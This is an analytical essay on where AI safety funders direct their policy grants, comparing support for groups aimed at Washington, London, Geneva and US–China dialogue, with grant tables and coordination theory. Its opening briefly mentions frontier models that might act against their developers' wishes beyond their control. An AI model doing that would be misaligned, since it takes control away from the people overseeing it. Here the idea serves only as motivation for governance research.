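# Washington or Geneva: where AI safety funders support policy work, and what it says about their views of international coordination

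## Who funds AI governance groups, and what the groups do

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models might help a small group make a biological weapon, or might act against their developers' wishes in ways the developers could not stop. Governments and AI companies have their own staff working on these risks, but most of this policy work outside them depends on a few AI safety funders. These are philanthropic bodies, such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose AI grants aim mainly to reduce catastrophic risks.

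Some of the groups that AI safety funders support try to influence the government of the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. Others try to influence British ministers or diplomats at the United Nations, or work on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. A funder choosing among these groups must have a theory of coordination, which is a view, stated or implied, of how states could come to follow common rules on AI, and in what order. Funders seldom explain their theories in full, so outsiders try to infer them from the grants.

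### What a policy group does with a grant

Grants mostly pay for people's time. If a government wants companies to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, someone has to work out which tests would detect those abilities and who could run them. Someone else turns the answer into a draft clause or a reply to an official consultation, then explains it to civil servants and legislators who may have a week to form an opinion. The same group may also train young specialists and help them get government jobs, so that future officials can understand this work, and convene meetings between people who would not otherwise talk.

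Groups combine these tasks differently. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, advises the British government on extreme risks, including AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also in London, does research and trains people for careers in AI governance. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, helps diplomats and UN officials who negotiate on AI.

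Funders describe a wide range of work as AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, invited people anywhere in the world to apply for money to support research, training and mentorship. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions grantees who built talent pipelines into government and others who arranged US–China discussions on AI and arms control. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* grant list includes a grant for a fellowship in European technology policy. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 recruitment notice, also counts engineering work as governance, including model evaluations and verification mechanisms (ways to check that a party to an agreement is keeping it).

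Many grants, including nearly all of SFF's 2025 recommendations, are for general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its charitable work. Such a grant shows that someone thought well of the organization, but it is weaker evidence that they cared where it would do its policy work.

### How much the funders give

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit with interests in AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems and animals. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and gives much of its attention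 to Asia and Europe. SFF organizes grant rounds for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz as well.

The fullest comparison of their size is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that itself makes grants in the field. The bulletin describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information. The table gives its figures as of November 1, 2026.

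| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Public grant lists for 2025; staff forecast for 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A staff member's post; a target in hiring materials that Longview later took down |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | SFF's own totals, for all causes |
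| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | A wiki entry for 2025; Macroscopic's own ceiling for 2026, for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | about $100 million | A job posting of August 2026 |

Founders Pledge is a charity through which entrepreneurs pledge to give away part of their wealth. According to its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed a little over $1 million to frontier AI projects in those six months.

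Several of these numbers are incomplete or cover more than AI. The $409 million is the sum of two Coefficient funds' public lists, which leave out some grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $351 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding," up from $168 million in 2024. Longview has also published a higher figure for 2025, over $75 million, but Manifund notes that it covers all of Longview's causes. Macroscopic Ventures describes its $100 million as a ceiling on grants and investments combined, including those for animal welfare. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), assigns about $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million for that year to AI. Astralis publishes no totals on its site, but according to the job posting, it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

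The growth in 2026 is nevertheless real, and it came faster than Coefficient Giving's leadership expected. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving says its AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million in 2025, about a third of Manifund's total for the organization. That is more than the combined totals in the table for Longview, SFF and Macroscopic, though some of the team's money went to evaluations and other technical work. Policy funding may not have grown in step with the total since then. The two largest of the big grants that Coefficient described in September 2026 went to technical research, with $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million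 for Redwood Research.

The funders in the table's five rows are not fully separate. Moskovitz, whose foundation is Coefficient's main source of money, also supplies $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in SFF's 2026 main round. Manifund warns that some dollars may appear in two rows. If Coefficient and SFF both back a group in 2026, both grants may come from Moskovitz's money, even though separate evaluators chose the group.

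### How they choose

At Coefficient, specialist staff investigate and propose grants. Luke Muehlhauser ran the whole governance portfolio until July 2026, when Caleb Watney took over US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser's team then became "AI Governance & International Policy." So the largest funder now has one team for US policy and another for the rest of the world, although Muehlhauser's team may still make some American grants. Watney's team works from Washington. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* lists its aims as building institutional capacity, supporting cross-party coalitions, and strengthening the organizations best placed to shape the technology.

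Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes three routes to a grant. Some groups submit a proposal, and others that Coefficient already supports get a renewal, often a larger one. In the third route, which has taken up more of the team's effort lately, staff spot a gap, look for a founder and help start the organization. Groups started this way are better evidence of the funder's strategy than groups that applied on their own. Even so, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient's chief executive wrote in the 2025 letter that the organization has no single theory of change for AI.

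Longview Philanthropy looks, among other things, for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full. Longview may therefore fund a project because Coefficient hasn't fully funded it, so the grant is weak evidence of whether Longview ranks that project above the ones Coefficient already covers. Macroscopic and Astralis mostly find grantees through their own research.

SFF works in a way that needs more explaining, because its grants do not express one person's strategy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* sets out the method; the "S" is for simulation. Twelve evaluators took part that year, six in a main track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom. Each one estimated, for the applications they assessed, how much good an extra dollar would do at every level of funding. In the simplest version an evaluator needs two numbers: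 the value *v* of the first dollar, and the amount *m* at which further dollars stop being worth giving. If the value falls in a straight line between the two, then after the group has received *x* dollars the next one is worth

*v* × (1 − *x*/*m*).

In an invented example, an evaluator sets *v* at 10 and *m* at $400,000 for a group in Geneva. Once the group has $200,000, the evaluator values the next dollar at 5 and would rather see it go to any application where it is still worth 6. The evaluators discuss their numbers and revise them. Tallinn, as funder, draws similar curves showing how much he values letting each evaluator direct another dollar. A program then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and the funder can adjust the results at the end.

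SFF designed the process to favor applications that at least one evaluator is excited about. If one evaluator wants to fund the Geneva group and a second thinks it worthless, the first can still direct money to it, while the second's share goes elsewhere. SFF states that the results do not represent the evaluators' "average" opinion. (An artificial thirteenth evaluator does average everyone's curves, but it accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million.) Tallinn's name appears beside the grants to both the Simon Institute and GovAI, but their support came from different evaluators. The Simon Institute's entire recommendation in 2025 came from main-track evaluators, while GovAI got nothing from them and drew almost all of its recommendation from the fairness track and the artificial average.

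Tallinn's views still matter because he decides whom to trust and publishes his priorities, which include speed limits for AI, liability laws, off-switches and certification of data centers. Nearly all of these would require a government to act, but none specifies which government should act first.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grantees is limited as evidence for two more reasons. Muehlhauser's impression is that nearly all its grants go to groups that applied, so a group that did not apply is unlikely to appear. The fund can also recommend charities in any country "except nations considered adversarial to the US," which presumably includes China. If so, the absence of Chinese grantees is due to an eligibility rule and doesn't show whether Tallinn thinks Chinese work matters.

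### Where a group sits and whom it addresses

A group's seat is where it is based, and its audience is the government or forum it tries to influence. CLTR's seat and audience are in the same place, and the Simon Institute's nearly are, since many UN bodies and national missions have offices in Geneva. GovAI is based in London but also writes for policymakers in Washington. Groups based in the United States can also have audiences abroad. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, who work at three American policy organizations, write about finding common cause with China on the loss of control over AI, and they planned to continue the work at a conference in Shanghai. Elmgren belongs to the international strategy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Counting grants by seat would assign that team's work to the United States.

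Grant records can also mislead about where a group is based, because the charity that receives the money may be a third party. SFF's 2025 recommendations list Founders Pledge, Inc. as the receiving charity for CLTR, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California as the one for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Sorting the grants by the receiving charity's legal address would therefore count both British groups as American.

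Audiences also differ in kind. Many groups address a single government, but the others work on forums, and the forums come in four types:

- A multilateral forum is open in principle to all states. The AI for Good Global Summit is one example; the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs it, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, discuss it among that summer's meetings.
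- A minilateral forum brings together a small, chosen group of states. In 2023 the G7 countries used theirs to agree on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- A bilateral forum has two governments in it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concerns the official US–China dialogue on AI safety, and points out that no single American agency clearly owns that diplomacy.
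- A Track II dialogue is unofficial: experts from different countries meet to inform or prepare official talks.

The best-known Track II example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Coefficient wants its China specialist to support forums of this sort. Money also comes from outside the AI safety funders. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Such meetings can carry on when governments are barely cooperating. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, argues that joint U.S.–China research intensified even as cooperation on policy broke down, and cites a shared glossary of AI terms from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua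 University.

A funder that wants states to follow common rules on frontier AI has four main options for additional money. It can fund groups that try to influence US policy first, or groups that focus on Britain, a middle power (a state other than the United States or China with diplomatic or technical weight). It can also fund work in Geneva and elsewhere in the UN system, or direct dialogue between the United States, China and other states.

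## What the grant records show about Washington, London and Geneva

Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025, but there is no complete public count of how much went to work aimed at Washington, London or Geneva. Coefficient Giving's April 2026 job notice, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes a portfolio of American and international policy research and advocacy but gives no split between the two. Comparing places therefore requires adding up individual grants.

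The seven groups in the table below cover the main places a funder might choose, but the sample isn't random and leaves out some large American grantees. Their grants total $29.1 million. That is only about a fifth of what the team directed in 2025, and Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's name until November 2025) didn't make all of these grants that year.

### Seven groups and their grants

Each of Open Philanthropy's grant entries has a recipient, an amount and a sentence or two on the purpose. Many also have a term, the number of years the money should last. Dividing the amount by the term gives a yearly rate, which can be used to compare grants of different lengths. In the table, "by November 2025" means only that the grant was made before Open Philanthropy changed its name.

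| Group | Seat | Award date | Amount | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | United States | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | 2 years | $5.76 million |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | United States | by November 2025 | $3,000,000 | 2 years | $1.50 million |
| CLTR | London | by November 2025 | £4,000,000 ($5,119,246), plus a match of up to £3,000,000 | 3 years | $1.71 million before the match |
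| GovAI | London | February and June 2025 | $6,236,820 | none stated | – |
| Tony Blair Institute | London | by November 2025 | $636,000 | 2 years | $0.32 million |
| Simon Institute | Geneva | 2024 | $1,461,194 | 2 years | $0.73 million |
| Safe AI Forum | – | by November 2025 | $1,167,513 | none stated | – |

The IAPS grant, listed as general support in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025), is the largest by a wide margin. Open Philanthropy also gave general support, at about a quarter of IAPS's yearly rate, to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI as a political issue, develops policy and runs educational programs.

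CLTR's grant is harder to compare with the others. Open Philanthropy committed £4 million and promised to match up to another £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. The fixed part is worth about $1.71 million a year. If CLTR raised the full £3 million over the same three years, the rate would be about $3.04 million a year, a little over half of what IAPS gets. But the grant covers biosecurity as well as AI, and the entry doesn't separate the two, so the AI portion must be smaller in either case.

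Open Philanthropy listed $2,995,207 for general support of GovAI and $441,613 for field-building in February 2025, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists another $2,800,000. The sum in the table is probably too low, because the June entry also refers to support in May. We can't calculate a yearly rate without knowing how long the grants were meant to last. GovAI was getting slightly more per year than IAPS if the money was for one year, and a little over half as much if it was for two.

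GovAI's funding picked up pace in late 2024. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $2.5 million in October, its first grant to GovAI since May 2023. Two more followed in November, one of $600,000 and one of $400,000, which Open Philanthropy (2024) spread over two years. The listed grants from October 2024 to June 2025 total $9.74 million, a little less than the two-year award to IAPS.

The remaining two groups received less. Open Philanthropy gave the Tony Blair Institute, a large London-based policy organization, $636,000 for specific papers, roundtables and policy briefings led by Jakob Mökander. The Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, got two grants from Open Philanthropy for "its work on AI policy." The Packard Foundation's two grants for the dialogues each cover 12 months, and its yearly support halved between 2025 and 2026.

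### IAPS and the Simon Institute

IAPS and the Simon Institute make the cleanest pair in the table, since both are think tanks working on AI governance and both had two years of general support from the same funder. The arithmetic is short:

- IAPS: $11,510,081 ÷ 2 = $5,755,041 a year
- Simon Institute: $1,461,194 ÷ 2 = $730,597 a year
- Ratio: $5,755,041 ÷ $730,597 ≈ 7.9

So Open Philanthropy gave the American group nearly eight times as much per year as the Geneva group. The Simon Institute's grant appears in two places with different descriptions, so a careless count could include it twice. Open Philanthropy described the institute as reducing catastrophic risks by fostering multilateral governance, while Good Ventures describes it as working on cooperation over frontier AI. Both descriptions fit because, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute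 was founded in 2021 to help the multilateral system deal with global catastrophic risks generally and later narrowed its work to AI.

The ratio compares awards from different years, and AI funding was growing quickly. IAPS's 2024 grants allow a fairer comparison. It received $3,011,895 in January of that year, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024), and another $828,049 from Open Philanthropy (2024) in April. Together these total $3.84 million, or 5.3 times the Simon Institute's yearly rate. If the money had to last the 15 months until the next IAPS grant, the ratio falls to about 4.2.

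The American group was therefore already ahead in 2024, by a factor of four or five. The rest of the gap opened in 2025, when IAPS got a much larger grant while the Simon Institute was still partway through its two-year award. The current gap depends on what happened when that award ran out in 2026.

No public notice of a renewal has turned up. This is weak evidence that Coefficient stopped funding the institute, because Coefficient's grant lists run late and omit some awards. A renewal at twice the old rate would lower the ratio of IAPS's current grant to the institute's to about 3.9. Without a renewal, Coefficient would now be giving the institute nothing, so there would be no ratio. The Simon Institute publishes its own fundraising history, which may well show whether there was a renewal sooner than Coefficient's database does. The institute also has other supporters. Manifund reports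 that the Astralis Foundation names it as a grantee.

### The same grants sorted by audience

So far the comparison has treated IAPS as a Washington group and GovAI as a London one, which is right about where they are based but not about whom they try to influence. The next table sorts the $29.1 million by location and by intended audience. It uses full amounts because two of the groups' grants have no stated length, and it leaves out CLTR's matching funds, which depended on other donors.

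| | Sorted by seat | Sorted by audience |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $14.51 million | $3.00 million |
| Britain | $11.99 million | $5.12 million |
| Geneva and the UN | $1.46 million | $1.46 million |
| Unofficial international dialogue | $1.17 million | $1.17 million |
| Several audiences, or none named | – | $18.38 million |
| Total | $29.13 million | $29.13 million |

The Safe AI Forum has its own row in both columns because its office location has little to do with the scientists it brings together.

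Groups based in the US received half of the money, and groups based in Britain received about two-fifths. But 63% of the money went to groups with no single audience, including IAPS, GovAI and the Tony Blair Institute. IAPS studies international governance, AI standards and compute governance, meaning control over the chips and data centers that advanced AI needs. GovAI writes for both Washington and London, and the Tony Blair Institute's briefings could be for any government. Only the Center for Responsible Innovation clearly focuses on US policy, and only CLTR clearly focuses on British policy.

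IAPS matters most here because its grant is almost 40% of the sample. If IAPS spends 12.7% of the money on international governance, that work gets as much per year as the Simon Institute's grant provides. If IAPS divided the grant evenly among its three stated subjects, international governance would get about $1.9 million a year, 2.6 times the Simon Institute's rate. Nothing suggests that the real split is even, but international governance would have to get far less than a third for Geneva to receive more.

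IAPS's international work differs from the Simon Institute's. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes an organization that educates diplomats and civil servants and connects them with technical experts. A paper on how Washington should approach Beijing is also international work, but it is written for American officials. Some, but not all, of the funding for "international governance" therefore counts as support for the UN.

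Between 10% and 73% of the sample is aimed at Washington. The low figure counts only the Center for Responsible Innovation, and the high figure adds every dollar in the unassigned row. I would not put much weight on any number in between without knowing how IAPS and GovAI divide their staff time. By contrast, work aimed directly at the UN or at unofficial dialogue comes to 9% under both ways of sorting.

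The totals by seat are also sensitive to individual grants. Open Philanthropy's grants from early 2025 include $5,423,018 to the University of Oxford for its AI Governance Initiative. Adding it raises the British total to $17.4 million and puts Britain ahead of the United States. The same list includes American grants, such as $1,610,178 for SeedAI and $240,597 for work on AI chip export controls at the Institute for Security and Technology. Adding these two raises the American total to $16.4 million, still $1 million behind Britain's.

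Britain would probably lose its lead in a full count. Coefficient Giving's job notice mentions past grants to the Meselson Center at RAND, a large American research organization, and Coefficient describes itself as an early supporter of the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank that Caleb Watney co-founded. Neither is in the sample. Even so, the Oxford grant is a good reason to doubt that Coefficient neglects British organizations.

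The export-control grant also shows why a project's subject is a poor guide to its audience. Chip export limits are largely about China, but US government officials write them.

Some grants went to groups with audiences in other middle powers. Open Philanthropy gave Good Ancestors $580,236 over two years to advocate for policies in Australia that would reduce catastrophic risks. This is about $290,000 a year, close to the Tony Blair Institute's annual rate. Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy, got $461,069. Global Shield received $2,320,000 for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, a description broad enough to cover work with almost any government.

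Coefficient's hiring gives a rough idea of where it expected to need more staff. In its April 2026 notice, it sought at least one grantmaker specifically for US policy, preferably living in Washington, and a China specialist fluent in Mandarin. It advertised no equivalent post for Britain or the UN, although the team's general grantmakers could cover both.

### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended

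The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended money for four of the seven groups in 2025. The amounts differ much less from group to group than Open Philanthropy's do. Part of the money came as matching pledges, which a group can collect only by raising money from other donors.

| Group | Total recommended | Matching pledge | Not dependent on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $756,000 | $696,000 | $60,000 |
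| IAPS | $572,000 | $300,000 | $272,000 |
| CLTR | $565,000 | $38,000 | $527,000 |
| Simon Institute | $400,000 | – | $400,000 |

IAPS's total from SFF is 1.4 times the Simon Institute's, compared with 7.9 times at Open Philanthropy. Without the matching pledges, the order changes completely, with CLTR first, the Simon Institute second, IAPS third and GovAI a distant last. That order doesn't reliably show how SFF ranked them, because applicants chose whether to take some of their money as a match, and SFF's process gave a boost to those who did. GovAI may have accepted a large conditional pledge because it was confident of finding the other donors.

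SFF's money also makes more difference to the smaller group, the Simon Institute. The $400,000 it gave the institute equals 55% of what the institute was getting each year from Open Philanthropy, while the $572,000 it gave IAPS equals only 10% of IAPS's yearly Open Philanthropy funding. IAPS got 7.9 times as much as the Simon Institute from Open Philanthropy alone, but about 5.6 times as much from the two funders combined.

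The pattern looks different across the whole SFF list, because there are many more American policy groups on it. Seven of them, counted fairly narrowly, are:

- the AI Policy Institute, $1,635,000
- RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $1,022,000
- the Foundation for American Innovation, $777,000
- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $772,000
- IAPS, $572,000
- Encode, $516,000
- the Secure AI Project, $383,000

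Groups based in the United States received $5.68 million. Four British groups (GovAI, CLTR, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) received $2.35 million, and the only entry for Geneva is the Simon Institute's $400,000. The American total is about 14 times Geneva's and 2.4 times Britain's. It would be higher under a broader definition of policy work that included the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that received $2,035,000.

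The seven American groups on this list received a mean of about $811,000 each, only roughly twice what the Simon Institute in Geneva received. Most of the 14-to-1 gap in total funding comes from the number of groups, and SFF can only choose among those that apply.

Groups focused on other regions also received money. The ILINA Program, which trains African researchers, received $369,000, the Singapore AI Safety Hub $336,000 and SaferAI, in France, $311,000. Each amount is close to the Simon Institute's. The published recommendations, which SFF says cover most of the round, do not include the Center for Responsible Innovation, the Tony Blair Institute or the Safe AI Forum.

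SFF's main round in 2026 was far larger than the year before. According to Manifund, it recommended 115 grants, up from 88, and the average grant rose from about $390,000 to $549,000. These figures do not show how much IAPS, GovAI, CLTR or the Simon Institute received, or whether their funding grew in step with the average. The 2026 figures are also still changing. SFF cut the total by about $1.4 million in the weeks after it announced the round, and in October it publicly withdrew one recommendation because of statements the recipient had made.

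### What the public databases leave out

Coefficient's public lists are too incomplete to support a regional comparison for 2026. As of November 1, they showed $286.9 million in grants for the year from its two relevant funds, while Coefficient expected to give around $1 billion in 2026 to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biology. Manifund found three announced awards missing from the database: the large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. None of these is a policy grant, but since Resolution's $160 million grant was missing for months, a $1.5 million grant to a Geneva think tank could also be missing.

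The lists for 2025 are fuller, but they also change. In two weeks of September 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates of some grants or moved them to another category. The $12 million drop is larger than the whole IAPS award. Individual amounts can change too. According to a note on Good Ventures' entry for IAPS's January 2024 grant, the amount changed that July. Anyone who repeats the sums in this section a year from now will probably get slightly different totals.

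American tax law bars private foundations from paying for election campaigns and heavily penalizes grants earmarked for lobbying. Donors who want to fund either one generally give personally or through other kinds of organization, so those gifts don't appear in a foundation's grant list. Coefficient is evidently interested in political advocacy, since its April 2026 notice invited applications from political strategists who have run or funded issue campaigns. Most of the unlisted gifts are probably aimed at American politics, so the grant lists likely understate spending on Washington.

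Some funding for Europe and Asia is also missing from the records. Astralis, which concentrates on those regions, does not publish its totals. Longview publishes little more, and the only figure it gives for its Frontier AI Fund is that the fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Manifund's Trace, a database launched in August 2026, tries to bring all of this grant data together and already covers $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. However, some of its totals are estimates supported by few listed grants. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, Trace itemizes only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

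Astralis may have given the Simon Institute more than Open Philanthropy did in its 2024 grant. It divided its first $30 million or so among more than 15 grantees, an average of roughly $2 million each, and anything close to that average would exceed Open Philanthropy's grant.

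## The case for funding Washington first

The argument for Washington starts with where the AI companies are. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, concludes that the federal government is likely to be the most consequential AI regulator in the world, because it has jurisdiction over all three companies and key parts of the chip supply chain.

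Among funders, Luke Muehlhauser has made the case most directly, though only briefly. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, called the United States "plausibly the most important jurisdiction" because the leading companies are there and because other countries sometimes follow it. He added that he knew much less about politics elsewhere, which is a reason for him to start in Washington but not for every funder. The post gave his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's, and this part of it takes up two footnotes. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes:

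1. US law reaches the leading Western developers and most of the largest computers that train AI.
2. Washington controls exports of key AI chips, so it has some hold on developers in other countries too.
3. No international agreement can bind the American developers unless the US government consents.
4. The US government can regulate those developers without waiting for any other state.
5. Once an American rule works, Washington can persuade other influential countries to adopt it.

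A funder who accepts all five steps should pay for American expertise and American law first, and expect international rules to come later.

The first two steps have the best support. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can stop American companies from selling abroad when a sale might threaten national security. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) describes a US rule limiting AI exports as a fundamental shift toward government-led regulation. Washington has used export controls on models as well as chips. By July 2026 it had lifted those on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after the company added safeguards, according to a video accompanying Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). The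 European Union can fine an American developer or keep its models off the European market, but it can't order the company to stop a training run in the United States.

The third step is true, but it doesn't show that funders should start with Washington. An agreement may need US consent without needing it first, and any agreement that covers Chinese developers needs China's consent just as much. The jurisdiction argument is therefore a good reason to prefer Washington to London or Geneva, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to talks between Washington and Beijing.

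Muehlhauser's model for the fifth step was the export controls of October 2022. The United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, home to other leading equipment makers, to adopt limits of their own. Muehlhauser agreed that the world needs global regulation, but he hadn't seen a proposal for a new multilateral agreement or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. An agreement on frontier AI would differ from the export controls, however, because Washington would have to persuade a rival to restrict itself, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict sales to another country.

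*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 post by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), cites as an inspiration the Nunn–Lugar program, through which Congress paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. Joe Biden called it the most cost-effective national security spending in American history. Congress passed the law by itself, but the work could go ahead only because Russia and its neighbors wanted the help. It is less clear what Congress could offer China in return for limits on AI.

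The United States might start with measures from Muehlhauser's list, such as requiring a license to develop frontier models, tracking advanced chips, and putting security features on the chips so that officials could monitor them or shut them down in an emergency. The economist Tyler Cowen called the chip features a proposal for a surveillance society and predicted that they would drive a lot of activity underground, in a response that a reader quoted under Lizka's repost of the list, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (2023). Muehlhauser had partly anticipated the problem of underground activity, since he wanted to track chips because developers could otherwise dodge the rules by using undeclared computers. But the United States would need the cooperation of other governments to track chips abroad.

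### What domestic politics will ratify

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, is the classic account of how domestic politics limits diplomacy. Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators from different states bargain with each other, and each also has to get the result ratified at home, through a formal vote or by winning over the officials and interest groups whose cooperation the deal requires. He called the set of agreements that would pass at home a state's "win-set." States can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

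As an invented example, suppose two states are negotiating over how strictly to limit frontier AI, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (foreign inspectors in every large data center). Let *u* be the strictest agreement that American politics would ratify. Let *m* be the weakest one that the other state would accept, because anything weaker would leave American companies too far ahead. A deal is possible only if

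*u* ≥ *m*.

If *u* is 30 and *m* is 50, no amount of diplomatic skill will produce a deal that survives in Washington. Domestic work that raised *u* to 55 would make any deal between 50 and 55 possible. Talks that persuaded the other state to accept 40 wouldn't produce a deal by themselves, but they would reduce the increase in *u* still needed from 20 points to 10. Funding Washington first is therefore a bet that a dollar spent there raises *u* by more than a dollar spent on dialogue lowers *m*, though nobody has measured either effect.

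American institutions make *u* hard to raise. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but a later president can abandon it. If the agreement requires new powers over companies, Congress still has to pass a law.

However, Putnam's theory doesn't require domestic work to come first. His main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. Some officials in each country already wanted the policy, but Putnam argued that they would have lost the domestic debate without the international deal. If AI policy works the same way, a funder who waits for American law before supporting diplomacy gives up one way of getting that law passed.

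### Coefficient's two policy teams

Open Philanthropy was trying to improve expertise in Washington long before 2026. It paid for a series of AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a policy forum there. The grant text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center*, calls identifying and empowering influential experts "a key component" of Open Philanthropy's AI policy strategy. In a job notice, *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, Open Philanthropy also sought someone to build relationships with both parties on its behalf, though it didn't expect that person to have to register as a lobbyist.

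The emphasis moved toward politics in April 2026, when Coefficient Giving advertised for US policy grantmakers, preferably in Washington. One profile it had in mind was a technical specialist who could explain AI capabilities and risks to policymakers there. Another was a coalition expert who would work out how coalitions form and shift, then invest in lasting support across parties. Another version of the notice describes the job as building up "the U.S. policy ecosystem and political coalitions" needed for good outcomes from AI. In Putnam's terms, these grantmakers would be working on what the United States could ratify.

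In July, Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy. He also took charge of government relations and a fund for economic growth and scientific progress. According to Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser helped recruit Watney to take US AI policy "off his plate," and Watney is eventually meant to take over all of it. Watney's team then advertised for several grantmakers and a chief of staff. Coefficient Giving expected new AI policy grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes substantially more. All the jobs required working in person at the Washington office, which had been only a preference in April.

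There is little evidence that the split reflects a decision that America matters more. Coefficient's stated reason was Muehlhauser's workload. Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* gives his title as managing director, the same rank as Watney's, so international policy now has a senior leader who will spend less time on Washington. The two teams' budgets would be much better evidence than their names.

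The split creates a practical problem for Muehlhauser's theory. That theory depends on American rules that other states could later be willing to copy, but Watney's team aims at "thoughtful U.S. governance of AI," and its published goals don't mention agreements with other countries. A licensing law that relies on secret American intelligence, for instance, might work well in the United States but be useless as an international model. Someone at Coefficient has to notice such problems while the law is still a draft, but the people who know most about foreign governments now work on the other team.

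Some grantees are also moving toward Washington. GovAI, the London research group, is building up a staff and a physical presence in DC and plans to have a head of US policy, according to its recruitment notice *DC Chief of Staff*.

### What three Washington groups can show

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) mainly does research for officials. In 2024 it published a proposal for checking the location of exported AI chips, which could help export officials detect smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometers away. In 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. IAPS can show that it worked on the idea before the bill appeared, but showing that the bill depended on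 its work is much harder, because other researchers were promoting similar ideas.

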